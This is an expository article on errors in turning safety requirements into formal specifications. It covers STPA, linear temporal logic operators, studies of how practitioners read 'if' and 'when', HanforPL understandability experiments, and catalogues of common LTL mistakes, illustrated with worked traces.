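# How accurately people turn safety requirements into formal specifications

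## What a formal specification is and how it can misstate a requirement

A formal specification is a requirement written in a language with exact mathematical meaning, usually a logic, so that a tool can check a system against it. Engineers write them for systems whose failure is dangerous or expensive, such as operating-system kernels, vehicle controllers and industrial robots. They normally start from a safety requirement, which is a statement, mostly in ordinary language, of what the system must or must not do to avoid harm. Somebody translates that statement into a formula, and formal verification then proves that the system meets the formula. The proof does not show that the translation is correct, so a system with a valid proof can still hurt someone if the formula differs from what the requirement's author wanted.

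The problem is as old as the field, but it matters more now that language models write so much code. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that AI widens it by producing plausible code faster than people can review it. He proposes writing more formal specifications, many of them drafted by AI, but these help only if they are correct.

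### From a hazard to a proof

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a common method of hazard analysis, safety engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and then the hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss under some environmental conditions. They draw a diagram of the commands each controller sends and what receives them, and ask when sending, withholding or mistiming each command would create a hazard. They turn each of these "unsafe control actions" into a constraint on the controller. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, translate such constraints into logical formulas by fixed rules. A model checker, a program that explores all runs of a model of the system, then either confirms that every run satisfies the formula or returns a run that breaks it.

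*Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Innes, Ireland and colleagues, 2023) follows this path for an automatic car door lock. A passenger might open a door while the car is moving, or might be unable to get out of a stationary car that is on fire, so the doors must be locked if and only if the car is moving. The lock controller cannot observe movement. It receives pulses from sensors on the wheels, and it must send the lock signal exactly when pulses arrive. The proof that this constraint on the controller ensures the one on the doors assumes that the sensors pulse exactly when the wheels turn, the doors lock exactly when the signal is on, and the wheels turn exactly when the car moves. Given these assumptions, the derivation takes a few lines of propositional logic, with no timing in it.

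If the car slides with its wheels locked, the pulses stop and the controller unlocks the doors while the car is moving, even though it meets its own constraint the whole time. The proof is still valid, but its premise about the wheels is false. Innes and colleagues took the idea from an aircraft-braking example by the software engineer Michael Jackson, and they note that it is closely related to an accident with a fly-by-wire aircraft.

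In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) explains why this keeps happening. A requirement is a condition on the environment, the world outside the machine. A programmer needs a narrower condition, one the machine can meet without any further knowledge of that world, and Jackson reserves the word "specification" for it. Zave, who developed the framework with him, treats domain knowledge as a separate part. In the car example, the domain knowledge is the claim about wheels and movement.

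The developers of seL4, an operating-system microkernel with a machine-checked proof, warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated", which may not be what you mean or want. The warning applies to their own confidentiality theorem. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that this theorem covers only the information channels visible in the hardware model. The theorem does not cover timing channels, so a program that learned a secret by measuring how long operations take would not contradict it.

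### Traces and the operators of linear temporal logic

Most safety requirements involve order in time, which linear temporal logic (LTL) can express but propositional logic cannot. Amir Pnueli proposed LTL for program verification in 1977. LTL describes traces, which are possible runs of a system. Each trace is written as an infinite sequence of states, and each state is the set of propositions true at that moment. For example, in the trace {person}, {person, stop}, {stop}, …, the machine is running when a person first appears, is stopped in the next state, and stays stopped after the person has gone. Here the dots mean that the last state repeats forever.

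T≫k denotes the trace T without its first k states. A plain proposition such as stop holds on T if it is true in the first state, regardless of later states. The temporal operators G, F, X and U can depend on later states. Their definitions below follow Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied how people misunderstand LTL.

| Formula | Condition on the trace T | Satisfies it | Violates it |
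|---|---|---|---|
| G stop ("always") | T≫k satisfies stop for every k ≥ 0 | {stop}, … | {stop}, {stop}, { }, … |
| F stop ("eventually") | T≫k satisfies stop for some k ≥ 0 | { }, { }, {stop}, { }, … | { }, … |
| X stop ("next") | T≫1 satisfies stop | { }, {stop}, { }, … | {stop}, { }, … |
| stop U reset ("until") | T≫k satisfies reset for some k, and T≫j satisfies stop for every j < k | {stop}, {stop}, {reset}, … | {stop}, … |
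| stop W reset ("weak until") | T satisfies stop U reset, or T satisfies G stop | {stop}, … | {stop}, { }, {reset}, … |

A system satisfies a formula when all of its traces do.

The only difference between U and W, which is easy to get wrong, is that U requires the second event to happen. Suppose a machine must stay still after detecting a person until an operator presses reset. The formula G(person → (stop U reset)) rejects the trace {person, stop}, {stop}, …, in which nobody ever presses reset and the machine stands still forever, although a safety engineer would accept that run. Replacing U with W fixes this. However, both versions accept the trace {person, reset}, { }, …, in which the machine runs throughout, because neither operator requires stop to hold if reset is already true when the person appears.

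LTL has no clock and no numbers. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals and measured quantities, and probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds probabilities.

### One sentence, four formulas

Each of these four formulas could be read as a translation of the requirement "when a person is detected, the machine stops". In them, *person* is true in the states where the detector reports a person, and *stop* is true in the states where the machine stands still.

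| Formula | What it requires | A trace it accepts that the author may not want |
|---|---|---|
| G(person → stop) | The machine stands still in every state with a detection | {person, stop}, { }, … The machine restarts the moment the detector loses the person |
| G(person → X stop) | The machine stands still in the state after each detection | {person}, {stop}, { }, … The machine pauses for one state and starts again |
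| G(person → F stop) | Each detection comes with a stop, at once or at some later time | {person}, {person}, {person}, {person}, {stop}, { }, … The machine keeps running past the person, for as long as it likes |
| person → F stop | If there is a detection in the first state, the machine stops at some time | { }, {person}, … The person arrives one state late and the machine never stops |

The version with a bare "stop" is too strict in one respect, because no physical machine halts in the instant of detection. If states are a millisecond apart, a good machine produces {person}, {person}, {person, stop}, … and fails the check. An engineer who wants the proof to go through may then write F in front of stop, which removes the failure but also removes the deadline. No finite test can refute G(person → F stop), because however long the machine has kept running, the stop might still come.

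The last formula is missing its G, the operator that means "always". This mistake is easy to make because the original English sentence has no word for "always", and readers assume it. When Greenman and colleagues asked people to write formulas from English sentences, a missing G was the most common error they saw.

The versions with "stop" and "X stop" are also incomparable, since neither implies the other. The trace {person, stop}, { }, … satisfies only the first, and {person}, {stop}, … satisfies only the second. The versions therefore can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest, so a careful author can't simply pick the strongest one.

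### Kinds of specification error

A formula accepts a set of traces, and in principle there is also a set of traces that its author would accept. The formula is faithful if the two sets are the same, and any difference between them is a specification error. The formula is too weak if it accepts a trace the author wanted to forbid, and too strong if it rejects a trace the author wanted to allow. It can be both. For example, G(person → stop) may be too strong because it forbids even a one-millisecond reaction time, and too weak because it allows the machine to restart as soon as the person leaves. Lahiri makes the same distinction using the terms soundness (the specification rejects no correct behaviour) and completeness (it rejects the incorrect behaviour).

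A formula that is too weak is much more dangerous for safety than one that is too strong. People tend to notice an overly strong formula because a good system fails the check and somebody asks why. If the formula is too weak, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look at the formula again.

A related problem is that a system can satisfy a formula vacuously, meaning for a trivial reason, typically because a condition in the formula never arises. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, uses an exact definition. A system that satisfies a formula φ does so vacuously if some part ψ of φ can be replaced with a new proposition x, which may be true or false in any state, and the system still satisfies the result, written ∀x. φ[ψ ← x]. In that case, ψ played no role. For example, if the detector is disconnected, person is never true, so G(person → stop) holds,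 and so does G(person → x) for every x.

A system can satisfy a sensible formula vacuously. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a rule that every request must receive an acknowledgement within a set time, which a system satisfies if it never issues a request. Other formulas are vacuous whatever the system. Fisman and colleagues give the example G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant), which mentions busy twice but is equivalent to G F grant, where busy does not appear. They prove that a formula has this inherent defect exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Checking for the defect is no harder, in terms of computational complexity, than checking whether the formula is satisfiable. A tool can therefore flag vacuity without knowing the author's intent, but a person has to judge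 whether the flag matters. In a cell that people seldom enter, for example, the designer may have hoped that a rule would never be triggered.

Errors of either kind, weak or strong, often arise because the person writing the formula reads a sentence differently from the person who wrote it. For example, an STPA analyst may record that "not providing" a command is hazardous in some context. Petzold and von Hanxleden point out that this can mean either that the controller must send the command in every state where the context holds, or that it must send it at least once during each unbroken stretch of such states. With person as the context and stop as the command, the trace {person}, {person, stop}, {person}, { }, … breaks the rule on the first reading but satisfies it on the second. An earlier set of translation rules, by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, used the stricter reading. Petzold and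 von Hanxleden prefer the looser one because STPA already has separate categories for commands that come too late or end too soon.

Petzold and von Hanxleden also found a logical error in the earlier rules. In the terms of the running example, the published formula for a command that comes too late was G((person → stop) ∧ ¬(person U stop)). They show that it rejects {person, stop}, …, where the command is on time in every state. Under the standard definition of U, person U stop is true whenever stop is true, so the second half of the formula rules out every run in which the machine stops. The first half then rules out every run in which a person is detected. The formula came from researchers who were building a method for safety analysis.

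The remaining source of error is a false assumption about the environment, as in the sliding car. In the machine example, the proposition `person` stands for the detector's report. If somebody is standing in a blind spot, `person` is false and all four formulas hold, whatever the machine does. Rereading the formulas will not reveal this error, because it lies in the assumption that the detector registers everyone present.

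### Why intent is hard to measure

Counting specification errors would require comparing formulas with what people intended, which nobody can observe directly. Lahiri says that the only oracle for a specification's correctness is the user. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) reaches the same conclusion because, apart from the user's own knowledge, there is only the natural-language description, which has no formal meaning to compare against. The person who wrote a requirement may not have decided exactly what it means, either. Someone who wrote "the machine stops" might never have considered whether it may start again. No known study directly measures how often domain experts misstate their own safety requirements. Existing studies use four substitutes for intent.

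The most convenient standard for grading answers is an answer key, a specification or judgement that the study treats as correct. Comparison with a key can be exact, since a tool can decide whether two LTL formulas accept the same traces. But somebody wrote the key by the same error-prone process as the answers, so it can also be wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit a benchmark of 161 programming problems with human-written reference specifications. They judged 80 of the references arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 13 further entries, the description allowed a valid reading other than the one in the key, so a defensible answer counted as a failure. Greenman and colleagues had the same problem with the phrase "Blue will turn on". They meant that a blue light is on now or later, but some participants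 wrote that it is off now and on later, which reflects a different reading of the English more than a mistake about logic. Wrong answers can also pass when the key and the answer are both impossible to satisfy, because the two are then equivalent.

A study can do without an answer key by giving several people the same sentence and counting how often they disagree about its meaning. If two readers interpret it differently, at least one of them has misread the author's intent. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they read it correctly. Lahiri describes a machine-written specification, labelled "strong" by expert reviewers, for a function that returns the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats. A function that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The reviewers missed this flaw, but an automated check that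 tests the specification against deliberately wrong outputs caught it.

Asking the author again later is the closest way to check what the author meant. The tool TiCoder, which Lahiri also describes, shows users concrete cases and has them approve or reject each one. For example, a user who asked for the shared elements of two lists rejects the answer [2, 2] for the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], which settles that repeats are unwanted. However, users judge only the cases they are shown, and they can approve a wrong one. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* treats it as a separate problem to keep users from wrongly believing that a specification matches their intent. Users may also reject a case because they have changed their minds, which is not evidence of an error in the original translation.

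Finally, researchers can wait for defects to turn up in verified systems. The newsletter Computer Things, in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), describes several proved-correct programs that pad text to a given width. The proofs concern the text's length as the programming language counts it, but users care about its width on the screen, and the two differ for some Unicode characters. Such cases cannot be artefacts of a questionnaire. However, they include only the errors that somebody hit, noticed and traced back to the specification, and there is seldom a count of the specifications that were correct. They also over-represent formulas that are too weak, since overly strict ones cause inconvenience more often than accidents.

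### Writing, reading and judging

What counts as an error also depends on the task. Greenman and colleagues separately tested how well people write formulas from English, read formulas back into English, and decide whether a given trace satisfies a given formula. Participants made more errors writing formulas than reading them. None of these exercises measured whether a correctly written and correctly understood formula would keep people safe.

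Judging whether a formula is adequate takes different knowledge from reading it. A person can correctly read G(person → X stop) as "whenever the detector reports a person, the machine stands still in the next state" and still not know whether it is adequate. If a state lasts a millisecond, no real machine can stop that quickly. If it lasts a second, somebody walking towards the blade covers more than a metre before the formula requires the machine to be stopped. The answer depends on the controller's cycle time, the distance from the detector to the blade and how fast the blade can brake, none of which the formula includes.

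## How practitioners read "if", "when" and "after" in requirements

A specification can go wrong before anyone writes a formula if the translator misreads the requirement. Conditional sentences are a good place to study this because they are common in requirements documents. Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues (2021), in *Causality in Requirements Artifacts*, labelled 14,983 sentences from 53 documents in 18 domains and found that about 28% describe one event bringing about another. Most of those sentences mark the connection with a cue word or phrase, such as "if". On a sample of 3,000 sentences, annotators agreed in only 84.4% of cases on whether a causal relation was present, even though they had attended a workshop and had a written guideline.

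A requirement that links two events with "if", "when" or "after" often leaves open whether the second event may also happen without the first and how soon it has to follow, so whoever formalises the requirement has to settle both.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

The requirement "if the detector reports a person, the machine stops" can be read in two ways. The first treats the report as a sufficient condition, so the machine must stop when there is a report but may also stop for other reasons. The second treats it as a necessary condition as well, so the machine may stop only if there is a report. Ignoring time, these readings are person → stop and person ↔ stop, respectively.

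Here the second reading would be a bad mistake, because it forbids the machine to stop for a fire alarm. In "if the guard is closed, the blade runs", however, safety depends entirely on the necessary half, that the blade runs only if the guard is closed. The formula guard → blade leaves this out, so it allows the blade to run with the guard open. The two sentences have the same grammar, but choosing the wrong reading makes the formula too strong for the first and too weak for the second.

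Some researchers have proposed settling the matter by convention. Fischbach, Hauptmann and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Causality Extraction from Requirements*, argued that people who write "if" in a requirement mean "if and only if". They cited EARS, a set of sentence templates for requirements, whose designers define a trigger the same way. This convention helps testers because it also settles what should happen when the condition is false. If "the system detects an error" were only sufficient for "an error message appears", a tester would have nothing to check when there is no error.

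The convention can produce contradictions when two requirements share a consequence. Suppose a second requirement demands an error message after a wrong password. If both mean "if and only if", an error without a wrong password makes the message compulsory under the first requirement and forbidden under the second. Fischbach, Hauptmann and colleagues therefore merge the two into (error ∨ wrong password) ↔ message. This removes the contradiction, but the meaning of each sentence now depends on all the others in the document. Adding a third cause of error messages later would change when the message is forbidden under the first two requirements.

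### What 104 practitioners understood

In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) showed 104 practitioners twelve conditional sentences and asked whether each condition was only sufficient or also necessary, and when the consequence had to occur. Some sentences came from NASA and ESA documents, some came from a car-door specification, and some were abstract versions. The car-door specification was a realistic showcase, not a production document. According to NLP4RE's *Industrial Tool Showcase*, it was "inspired by" the way Mercedes-Benz writes specifications.

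The practitioners gave 1,248 answers on necessity. In 51% of them, they read the condition as only sufficient, which matches the ordinary logical reading of "if" as plain implication. In 46.9%, they read it as also necessary, which matches the proposal that "if" means "if and only if". In the rest, they took neither side.

The practitioners disagreed about necessity even when they were familiar with the subject of the sentence. Fischbach and colleagues found that certain cue phrases were associated with particular interpretations.

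A translator needs a full reading of a sentence, which covers both necessity and timing. More than half of the practitioners chose the same full reading for only two of the twelve sentences (53 of 104 and 56 of 104).

Nobody asked the people who wrote the sentences what they meant, but these counts still give a minimum rate of misreading if each writer had exactly one full reading in mind. At most 52 of the 104 practitioners can have picked that reading for ten of the sentences, and at most 53 and 56 for the other two. So for each of the twelve sentences, at least 48 practitioners (46%) missed the intended meaning. The assumption may be wrong, since a writer who never thought about timing had no full reading for anyone to miss. On a real project, readers could also have asked the writer. Nobody in this survey had to write a formula, but a practitioner who picks the wrong reading and translates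 it flawlessly into logic has still made a specification error, and comparing the formula with their own understanding of the sentence will not reveal it.

Software that translates requirements must also treat a condition as either only sufficient or both sufficient and necessary. In *Automatic Creation of Acceptance Tests by Extracting Conditionals from Requirements*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2022) responded to the survey by letting users choose between these readings in CiRA, their tool for turning conditional sentences into test cases. For "If A is valid and B is false, then C is true", the sufficient reading produces one test, in which C must be true. Treating the condition as also necessary adds two tests in which C must be false.

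Other tools fix a meaning in advance. In FRETISH, the restricted English of NASA's requirements tool FRET, "if", "when", "where" and "upon" are synonyms. Each refers to the moment a condition changes from false to true (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*). A newer keyword, "whenever", refers to every moment the condition is true. Suppose a rule requires an immediate stop "if" a person is present. The trace { }, {person, stop}, {person}, … satisfies it, although the machine restarts with the person still there. With "whenever", the same trace breaks the rule. If the writer gives no timing, FRETISH assumes "eventually", which sets no deadline.

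Automatic translators also have difficulty recovering timing that a requirement's author never stated. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which tested a system built on language models, reports this as the most common failure on difficult aerospace requirements. When a sentence did not clearly indicate timing, the models tended to default to F, the "eventually" operator.

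### A formula from the survey, checked by hand

To show what the answers would mean for a translator, Fischbach and colleagues mapped them to logical formulas. One of these is □(¬F ⇒ ¬◇G). The symbols □ and ◇ mean "always" and "eventually", and the letters F and G are here not operators but the condition and the consequence. With "error" as the condition, "message" as the consequence and the operators written as in the earlier tables, the formula becomes

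G(¬error → ¬F message).

This formula rejects the most ordinary case, where an error occurs and a message follows. In English it sounds like "if there is no error, no message will ever appear", which seems to allow that case and to be a fair account of a necessary condition whose consequence may come later. Consider the trace { }, {error}, {message}, { }, …, with the last state repeating forever. The first state has no error, but F message is true there because a message appears two states later. The formula therefore fails in the first state and rejects the trace.

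The problem is that ¬F message covers the whole future, while ¬error covers only the present state. The formula is equivalent to G(F message → error), which requires an error in every state where a message appears then or later. The error must therefore be present from system start until the last message has appeared.

Adding the sufficient half, G(error → F message), makes things worse, because the two halves together are equivalent to G(error ↔ F message). Once a state has no error, no message may follow, so no error may follow either. Under this formula, an error can therefore go away but never arise.

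A formula closer to the English is ¬G W F in the survey's letters, or ¬message W error in the example's notation. It forbids messages until the first error, so it accepts the trace above and rejects {message}, {error}, …, where the message comes too early. But it restricts nothing after the first error, so it also accepts { }, {error}, {message}, { }, {message}, …, where no new error occurs before the second message.

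To require a new error for each further message, one can add G(message → X(¬message W error)). This version rejects a message that stays on the screen for two states after the error has gone. Whether it should depends on whether "a message appears" refers to the start of a display or to each moment of it. The English sentence doesn't specify which, so even a translator who knows to use the weak-until operator still needs to ask.

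### Fixing the meaning in advance

An obvious remedy for ambiguity in ordinary English is a restricted English in which each sentence form has one official meaning. Researchers have proposed many such languages but rarely tested them on readers. In *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification*, Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 133 studies of restricted languages for requirements and found that most approaches had no validation or only proof-of-concept examples. Users often like these languages. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a case study on an aircraft engine controller, people who had worked with the restricted language FRETISH called its sentences "much more clear" than the originals, although a sentence can seem clear to a reader who has misunderstood it.

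In *Systematic adaptation and investigation of the understandability of a formal pattern language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues (2024) directly measured how well people understand HanforPL, a restricted English used for automotive requirements. Each HanforPL sentence follows a template, such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most d time units", and each template has a fixed formula. Participants saw a sentence and a timing diagram showing when R and S are true over a few seconds, then judged whether the behaviour in the diagram satisfied the sentence. A program can compute the right answer from the formula, so the answer key does not depend on anyone's opinion of what the English should mean.

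For the first experiment, Henkel and colleagues recruited computer scientists and requirements engineers, mostly through contacts in the car industry. Of the 37 who finished, they excluded one who had misunderstood the task. Each participant judged four diagrams against each of 17 templates, 68 in all. The 26 people with no training in HanforPL answered 75% correctly and the ten with some training 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers deliberately chose many diagrams that test awkward cases, so the error rate of about a quarter is not an estimate for everyday use.

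In their second experiment, Henkel and colleagues used the same diagrams, plus two more ordinary ones for each template. The 163 participants, mostly computer science students, received course points for taking part. Ninety randomly chosen participants saw the original 17 templates, and the other 73 saw a version in which the researchers had reworded ten of them. The table gives the share of correct answers on the four original diagrams for some of the templates.

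| Template, original wording | Practitioners | Students, original wording | Students, revised wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| R holds | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| initially R holds | 94% | 95% | not reworded |
| if R holds, then S previously held | 79% | 74% | not reworded |
| if R holds, then S holds after at most d time units | 76% | 70% | not reworded |
| R holds after at most d time units | 71% | 66% | 91% |
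| if R holds, then S holds for at least d time units | 69% | 53% | 71% |
| once R becomes satisfied, S holds for at least d time units | 64% | 58% | 71% |
| if R holds for at least d time units, then S holds afterwards | 60% | 55% | 83% |
| once R becomes satisfied and holds for at most d seconds, then S holds afterwards | 53% | 52% | 54% |

People make almost no errors on simple statements about one proposition. Scores fall as sentences combine a trigger, a delay and a duration, and they are close to chance for the last template in the table.

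### The phrases that readers got wrong

Readers did worst on "once R becomes satisfied" in diagrams where R is true from the start. In HanforPL the phrase refers only to a change from false to true, so if R is true at the start, the rule imposes no requirement. Only 11% to 17% of the practitioners, depending on the template, and 6% to 13% of the students who saw the original wording answered in line with this. These scores are too far below 50% to come from guessing. Most readers understood R to have been false just before the diagram began.

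This difference is dangerous in a safety rule because reviewers can think the formula is stronger than it is. For example, the formal rule "once *person* becomes satisfied, *stop* holds for at least 5 seconds" doesn't require the machine to stop if somebody is already standing in the cell when the controller starts, but most reviewers would believe that it does.

With "afterwards", readers disagreed about whether S has to follow the trigger immediately or can come later. HanforPL requires it immediately. In the three diagrams that tested this, 53%, 50% and 42% of the practitioners answered correctly. They also disagreed about how long S has to last. A short interval is enough, but in one diagram all six participants with little or no training in logic thought S had to stay true permanently.

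While preparing their first experiment, Henkel and colleagues noticed that HanforPL, a language meant to remove ambiguity, used the phrase "holds after at most" in two incompatible ways. In "R holds after at most d seconds", R must be true without interruption from then on. In "if R holds, then S holds after at most d seconds", S only needs to be true for a short while. They describe the inconsistency as an oversight from when they extended the language, and they left it in to see which sense readers would favour. For the conditional form, 89% and 92% of practitioners gave the official answer in the two relevant diagrams. For the unconditional form, 53% did so in both.

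Henkel and colleagues regard "previously held" as unproblematic, although it could also have been ambiguous, since it could mean that S held right up to the moment of R or only at some time before. The official answer is the looser reading, and 78% and 89% of the practitioners gave it. Practitioners did worse when events coincided. Only 47% accepted a diagram for "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" in which R and S became true together, even though this satisfies the sentence. Many seem to have expected a cause to come before its effect. A reader with that expectation would conclude that a machine violated the requirement if it was already standing still when the person arrived.

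Practitioners also differed on whether "if" introduces a sufficient or a necessary condition. The template "if R holds, then S holds as well" is a plain implication, so S may be true without R. When a diagram showed S true without R, 36% of the practitioners reported a violation. Henkel and colleagues class this as denying the antecedent, the familiar fallacy of inferring from "if R, then S" that without R there is no S. In the survey by Fischbach and colleagues, this reading of "if" was one of two acceptable answers, and almost half of the answers reflected it. It is an error in HanforPL only because the language gives the template an official meaning, which a large minority of readers do not get from the word "if".

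### Whether training or rewording helps

Among the practitioners, self-rated experience in formal logic correlated strongly with the number of correct answers (r = 0.65). Experience in requirements engineering did not correlate significantly, and both the best and the worst participants rated their own understanding of that field highly. This suggests that logic training helps more than professional experience in reading such templates, but only six of the 36 practitioners had little or no logic training. The correlation with logic experience was much weaker among the students (about 0.25), which Henkel and colleagues attribute to the students' similar backgrounds. Logic training also did not help much with the diagrams where R was true from the start, on which the practitioners who had it scored between 13% and 20%.

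The random split in the second experiment isolates the effect of the rewording. Across all six diagrams per template, the share of correct answers for the ten revised templates rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points. This small average combines large increases and large decreases.

Adding "persistently" to "R holds after at most d time units" raised the score by 28 points, the biggest gain for any template. But in the simplest template, changing "R holds" to "R holds persistently" lowered the share of correct answers for one diagram from 92% to 69%. Henkel and colleagues suspect that readers thought the new wording was satisfied as long as R kept the same value, whether true or false.

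Replacing "afterwards" with "immediately" raised correct answers by 20 points in one template. In a longer template, which sets a minimum duration for both R and S, the change raised correct answers from 16% to 83% for the diagram that tested whether S may come later. Correct answers fell by between 13 and 25 points for three other diagrams, because readers could not tell whether "immediately" counts from the moment R has lasted long enough or from the moment R begins. In the last template of the table, correct answers rose by 56 points on one diagram and fell by 21 and 34 points on two others, leaving the overall average unchanged.

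Henkel and colleagues conclude that HanforPL is useful in practice because the templates engineers use most often are among those people read well. Results for the two ordinary diagrams they added for each template partly support this. Students who saw the original wording judged 86% of the ordinary diagrams correctly, compared with 72% of the difficult ones. But they still got about one in seven of the ordinary diagrams wrong, although these were chosen to be easy. The participants also read single letters in place of the longer expressions found in real requirements, and Henkel and colleagues expect that scores could be much lower with those expressions.

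The experiments tested reading, so they show how an engineer could choose the wrong template, but not how often this would happen. An engineer who picks a template because its English matches what they want will get its official formula, even if that formula differs from their understanding of the words. A colleague who reviews the sentence and shares that understanding will approve it. Restricted English ensures that the computer always interprets a sentence the same way, which is an improvement over the twelve sentences in the survey, but people may still interpret it differently from the computer.

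Changing "once R becomes satisfied" to "if R becomes satisfied" made almost no difference for the rule that starts with the person already in the cell, and scores stayed between 8% and 17%. Henkel and colleagues had expected this. They saw no way to express the official meaning in the sentence without making it too complicated, and they treat it as something that users of HanforPL have to be taught.

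## Errors that students and researchers make in linear temporal logic

HanforPL lets engineers write requirements as English sentences, but those who write LTL directly must choose the right operators themselves. People who know the logic often choose the wrong ones, even when the requirement is one sentence long. Greenman and colleagues began studying the problem after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake in a short introduction to LTL at the start of a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which had some knowledge of LTL, noticed the mistake.

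Their first study ran from 2020 to 2022 in four rounds. In round 1, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote questions for one another, and a program directed attention to the questions that caused disagreement. This exposed difficulties that an expert might not have thought to test. The later rounds used the most revealing questions. Round 2 had 57 students from the next year's course, round 3 had 29 researchers, and round 4 had 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. All 29 researchers had encountered LTL before, and 22 worked at least partly on formal methods or verification.

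The questions were about a panel of three coloured lights or, in round 4, a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight. Participants wrote formulas, read them and judged whether traces satisfied them. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Task | Round 2, students | Round 3, researchers | Round 4, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
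| Trace and formula | about 12% | about 3% | about 14% |

Greenman and colleagues give no overall error rate for the trace task, so the rate in the last row is the number of errors they counted divided by the number of answers. The figures for researchers are based on only 58 formulas, two from each researcher, and about 16 of those were wrong.

The error rates for reading formulas are probably too low. Someone can translate red U green as "red is on until green is on" by copying the operator's name, so a grader can't tell whether they know what it means. Greenman and colleagues added the trace task after round 1 partly for this reason.

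### Mistakes, misconceptions and other readings

In this research, a mistake is any wrong answer, including a careless slip, while a misconception is a wrong idea about the logic. The difference matters for safety because an engineer who rechecks a formula may well catch a slip, but one who misunderstands an operator will approve the same wrong formula every time. A single answer seldom shows whether a student slipped or has a misconception, so students thought aloud in round 4.

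A correct answer can also hide a misconception. The formula (x U y) ∧ F y is equivalent to x U y, so it passes any automatic check. But someone who adds F y probably believes that U does not already require y to happen.

A program checked whether each of the students' formulas was equivalent to the answer key. Two of the researchers then sorted the wrong ones by hand. They developed a set of labels over eight rounds and finally labelled 28 formulas independently to test their agreement. Their Cohen's kappa, a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.91. One of them labelled the remaining formulas and the other spot-checked the labels. Greenman and colleagues acknowledge that the coders could still be biased, because such a score shows only that they share their biases.

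The label "reasonable variant" covers formulas that differ from the answer key but fit another reading of the prompt, such as "off now and on later" for "Blue will turn on". The researchers gave this label to 18 of the 285 formulas in round 2. Counting those 18 as correct would lower that round's error rate from 47% to about 41%. The researchers reworded some prompts before round 3 and used the label only once in that round, so ambiguous English explains little of its 28% error rate.

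### The main errors, with a trace for each

The table below shows five errors from Greenman and colleagues' catalogue. Most rows use propositions chosen to suit a machine. In each row, the trace satisfies one of the two formulas and violates the other. As before, the last state of each trace repeats forever.

| Error | Intended formula | Formula written | Trace that separates them | Written formula |
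|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "always" | G(fault → G stop) | G(fault → stop) | {fault, stop}, { }, … | Too weak |
| Missing "eventually" | G(engine → F headlight) | G(engine → headlight) | {engine}, {headlight}, … | Too strong |
| Strong until in place of weak | stop W reset | stop U reset | {stop}, … | Too strong |
| Exclusive until | on U (¬on ∧ arrived) | on U arrived | {on}, {on, arrived}, … | Too weak |
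| Wrong time step | locked U (stopped ∧ F clear) | (locked U stopped) ∧ F clear | {locked, clear}, {stopped}, { }, … | Too weak |

Leaving out "always" (G) was the most common error when people wrote formulas, with 47 cases in round 2, 7 among the researchers and 10 in round 4. Every writing prompt led to at least one case. People leave G out at the front of a formula, as in person → F stop, and also inside it. In the table's example, the machine should stay stopped permanently after a fault, but the written formula allows it to restart as soon as the fault signal clears.

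When reading formulas, people tend to make the opposite mistake and assume an "always" that is not there. The formula red → X X X red requires only that if the light is on in the first state, it is also on three states later. Four researchers and four of the 11 students in round 4 misread it, mostly as a rule about every moment when the light is on. The trace {red}, { }, { }, {red}, { }, … satisfies the formula but breaks that rule. This is a problem for code review, because a writer who forgets G and a reviewer who assumes it is there will both think the formula is right.

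Participants left out "eventually" less often, 10 times in round 2, never in round 3 and 3 times in round 4. In the table's example, the headlight may come on after the engine does, but the written formula requires both to come on in the same state. A correct locomotive would fail a check against that formula, so somebody would probably find the error.

People confused weak and strong until mainly in the reading and trace tasks. Half of the students in round 2, 9 of the 11 students in round 4, and two researchers thought that x U y can hold on a trace where y never happens. Someone who believes this and writes stop U reset gets a formula that is too strong, as in the earlier reset example.

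The same confusion becomes dangerous in an assumption. Suppose an engineer proves that a machine is safe provided that stop U reset holds, and believes the proof covers every run. It covers only runs in which somebody eventually presses reset. A stronger condition makes the rule that depends on it weaker, so the last column of the table would be reversed if these formulas stood to the left of an implication.

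"Exclusive until" is the belief that "x until y" requires x to become false when y becomes true. It accounted for 15 reading errors in round 2, 5 in round 4 and 1 among the researchers. English encourages this belief, as Prasad, Greenman and colleagues illustrate with two sentences about a robot in their 2026 talk, *Eventually, Understanding*. If the robot's motor is on until it reaches the destination, most people would expect the motor to stop there, but if the robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, nobody expects it to leave at that instant. LTL's until never requires the change, so `on U arrived` allows the motor to keep running on arrival.

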